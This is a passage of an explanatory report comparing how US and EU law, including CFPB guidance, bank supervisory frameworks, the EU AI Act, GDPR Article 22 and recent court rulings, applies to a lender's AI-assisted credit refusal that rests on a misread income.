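The CFPB had issued two circulars on how it interpreted existing law for credit refusals involving AI. *Circular 2022-03* reminded lenders that they must explain a refusal even if they used advanced algorithms, as CU Times (2022) reported. Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), lenders could not choose the closest reason from a sample form listing common reasons if it did not accurately describe why they had refused the loan.

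The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It said the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" but that it would not rely on the documents while it reviewed them.

The withdrawal did not repeal the Act or Regulation B, and the official interpretation was not on the list. A lender therefore still has to give accurate reasons, whatever technology it uses. Enforcement may be weaker, since the CFPB announced it would limit its enforcement to what statutes require. But other federal agencies share responsibility for the Act, and applicants can sue lenders that break it.

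Bank supervisors have also changed their guidance on model risk, meaning the harm that can come from relying on a model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other federal agencies on 17 April, replaced guidance from 2011. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic, and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them.

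The invented lender's whole system might therefore fall outside the guidance, because both language models are generative AI and the formula is one division and a comparison. An examiner could argue that the formula is covered if the lender chose the 36% limit by analysing which borrowers defaulted. Even then, the guidance would not cover the model that misread the income.

The footnote that excludes generative AI still directs banks to use their own risk management to decide what controls it needs. The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, but supervisors can act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice.

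The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. Following a recent executive order, the framework uses the term "super intelligence" for what the law calls artificial intelligence. It covers credit decisions, among other uses, and its sixteen components include testing, human control, performance monitoring and documentation (OCC, 2026). The OCC suggests classifying a system by its possible consequences instead of its technical sophistication. On that basis, the model that reads bank statements should have strict controls, although its task looks clerical.

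The OCC's framework does not create new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners in September, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. The three federal agencies also announced plans to ask banks formally about their use of AI. That request would not impose new rules either, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

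### What the EU AI Act will require

The lender's system probably counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which classifies systems for assessing individuals' creditworthiness that way, except those that detect fraud. The Act can exempt systems that perform narrow tasks, such as turning documents into structured data, and the lender might argue that its first model does only that. But the exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, and profiling includes automatically evaluating someone's economic situation.

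Three of the Act's articles bear most directly on predictability.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works. It does not require the system to be able to reproduce its outputs. For the invented lender, a useful log would include the statements, the recorded income, the ratio, the decision and the version of each model.

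Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too readily, and override its output. An employee who saw only "38.6%, refuse" and the draft letter could not detect the misread income. The lender would also have to show the employee the statements and allow enough time to read them.

Article 15 requires the system to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to "perform consistently in those respects" throughout its life. The provider must declare in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how accuracy was measured. A lender that builds its own credit system on a rented model would normally be the provider, so it would have to make this declaration even though it may not control updates to the model.

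"Consistently" in Article 15 refers to performance, so it does not seem to require identical decisions. It could therefore allow changes like those in Han's statistical model, whose overall performance was practically the same before and after the update, although 23 people would have received a different decision. A lender could describe such a system as consistently accurate, although those applicants could reasonably call it inconsistent.

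The declared accuracy depends on what the lender measures. Suppose the first model misreads 50 incomes in 10,000 applications, and eight of those mistakes change the decision. The model reads 99.5% of incomes correctly, but 99.92% of decisions are the same as they would have been with correct incomes. Neither figure shows how many of the eight applicants were wrongly refused. The Act does not set a minimum percentage or specify which of these measures to use.

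Technical standards should eventually make such questions easier to answer. Once the EU publishes references to them in its Official Journal, a system that follows them will be presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. The standards committee had not finished them as of July 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The European Commission also has to issue guidelines, including on risk management, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). A lender designing a system now must therefore choose its own measures and be ready to defend them.

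The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July, postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The new date for credit assessment is 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Systems already on the market by then will generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. Whether replacing the underlying language model counts as such a change could matter a great deal to lenders.

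### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

Applicants in the EU already have protection, before 2027, under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the applicant explicitly consents. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must let the applicant reach a person, give their side and contest the decision.

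In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender a score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, applicants could lose their protection, because the lender would not know how the score worked and the agency would not have made the final decision.

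If the invented lender paid another company for a credit score and nearly always followed it, the ruling would mean that Article 22 applied to that company too. It is less clear whether Article 22 would apply to a company that supplied only an income figure, since SCHUFA's score predicted how likely the person was to repay.

In February 2025, the Court ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court held that this means explaining the procedure and principles actually used, in a way the person can understand. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough, but explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result may be.

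For the misread application, such an explanation could be: "We recorded your monthly income as 2,590. We would have approved the loan if it had been at least 2,778." The applicant, who earns 2,950, would see that the recorded income was wrong. They could also ask for a copy of their data and have the income corrected. If a firm claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

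The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, goes further for many personal loans. Consumers can ask for human intervention, an explanation and a review if the assessment *involved* automated processing, so a lender could not avoid this duty by having someone approve the formula's result.

### What the lender would have to prove

The table compares the main questions the invented lender would face over its refusal.

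| Question | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the lender refuse? | It must name the principal factors it actually used | It must explain how it used the applicant's data to reach the result |
| Was the income correct? | Regulation B does not require the letter to state the figure | The applicant can see the figure and have it corrected |
| How accurate is the system? | No required level, though examiners may ask for tests | From December 2027, an appropriate level, which the provider must declare |
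| Would it decide the same way again? | Regulation B does not ask | From December 2027, its performance must be consistent, but outputs need not be identical |
| Can a person review the refusal? | Regulation B gives no such right | Yes, for solely automated decisions and many consumer loans |
| What must the lender keep? | The application, the information it used and the reasons, generally for 25 months | From December 2027, automatic logs too, generally for at least six months |

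A US lender could meet its duty to explain with a log showing that the code received an income figure of 2,590 and refused the loan because the ratio was 38.6%. Comparing that log with the bank statements would prove that the lender had turned down someone who qualified. Regulation B would still not require the lender to reverse the decision, provided the mistake did not involve discrimination.

An EU lender could not rely on the log in the same way once the applicant challenged the income figure. It would have to correct the figure, and a proper review should then approve the loan. But this protection depends on the applicant requesting an explanation, and someone who trusts the bank's arithmetic may never do so. The lender therefore still needs to look for misread incomes itself.
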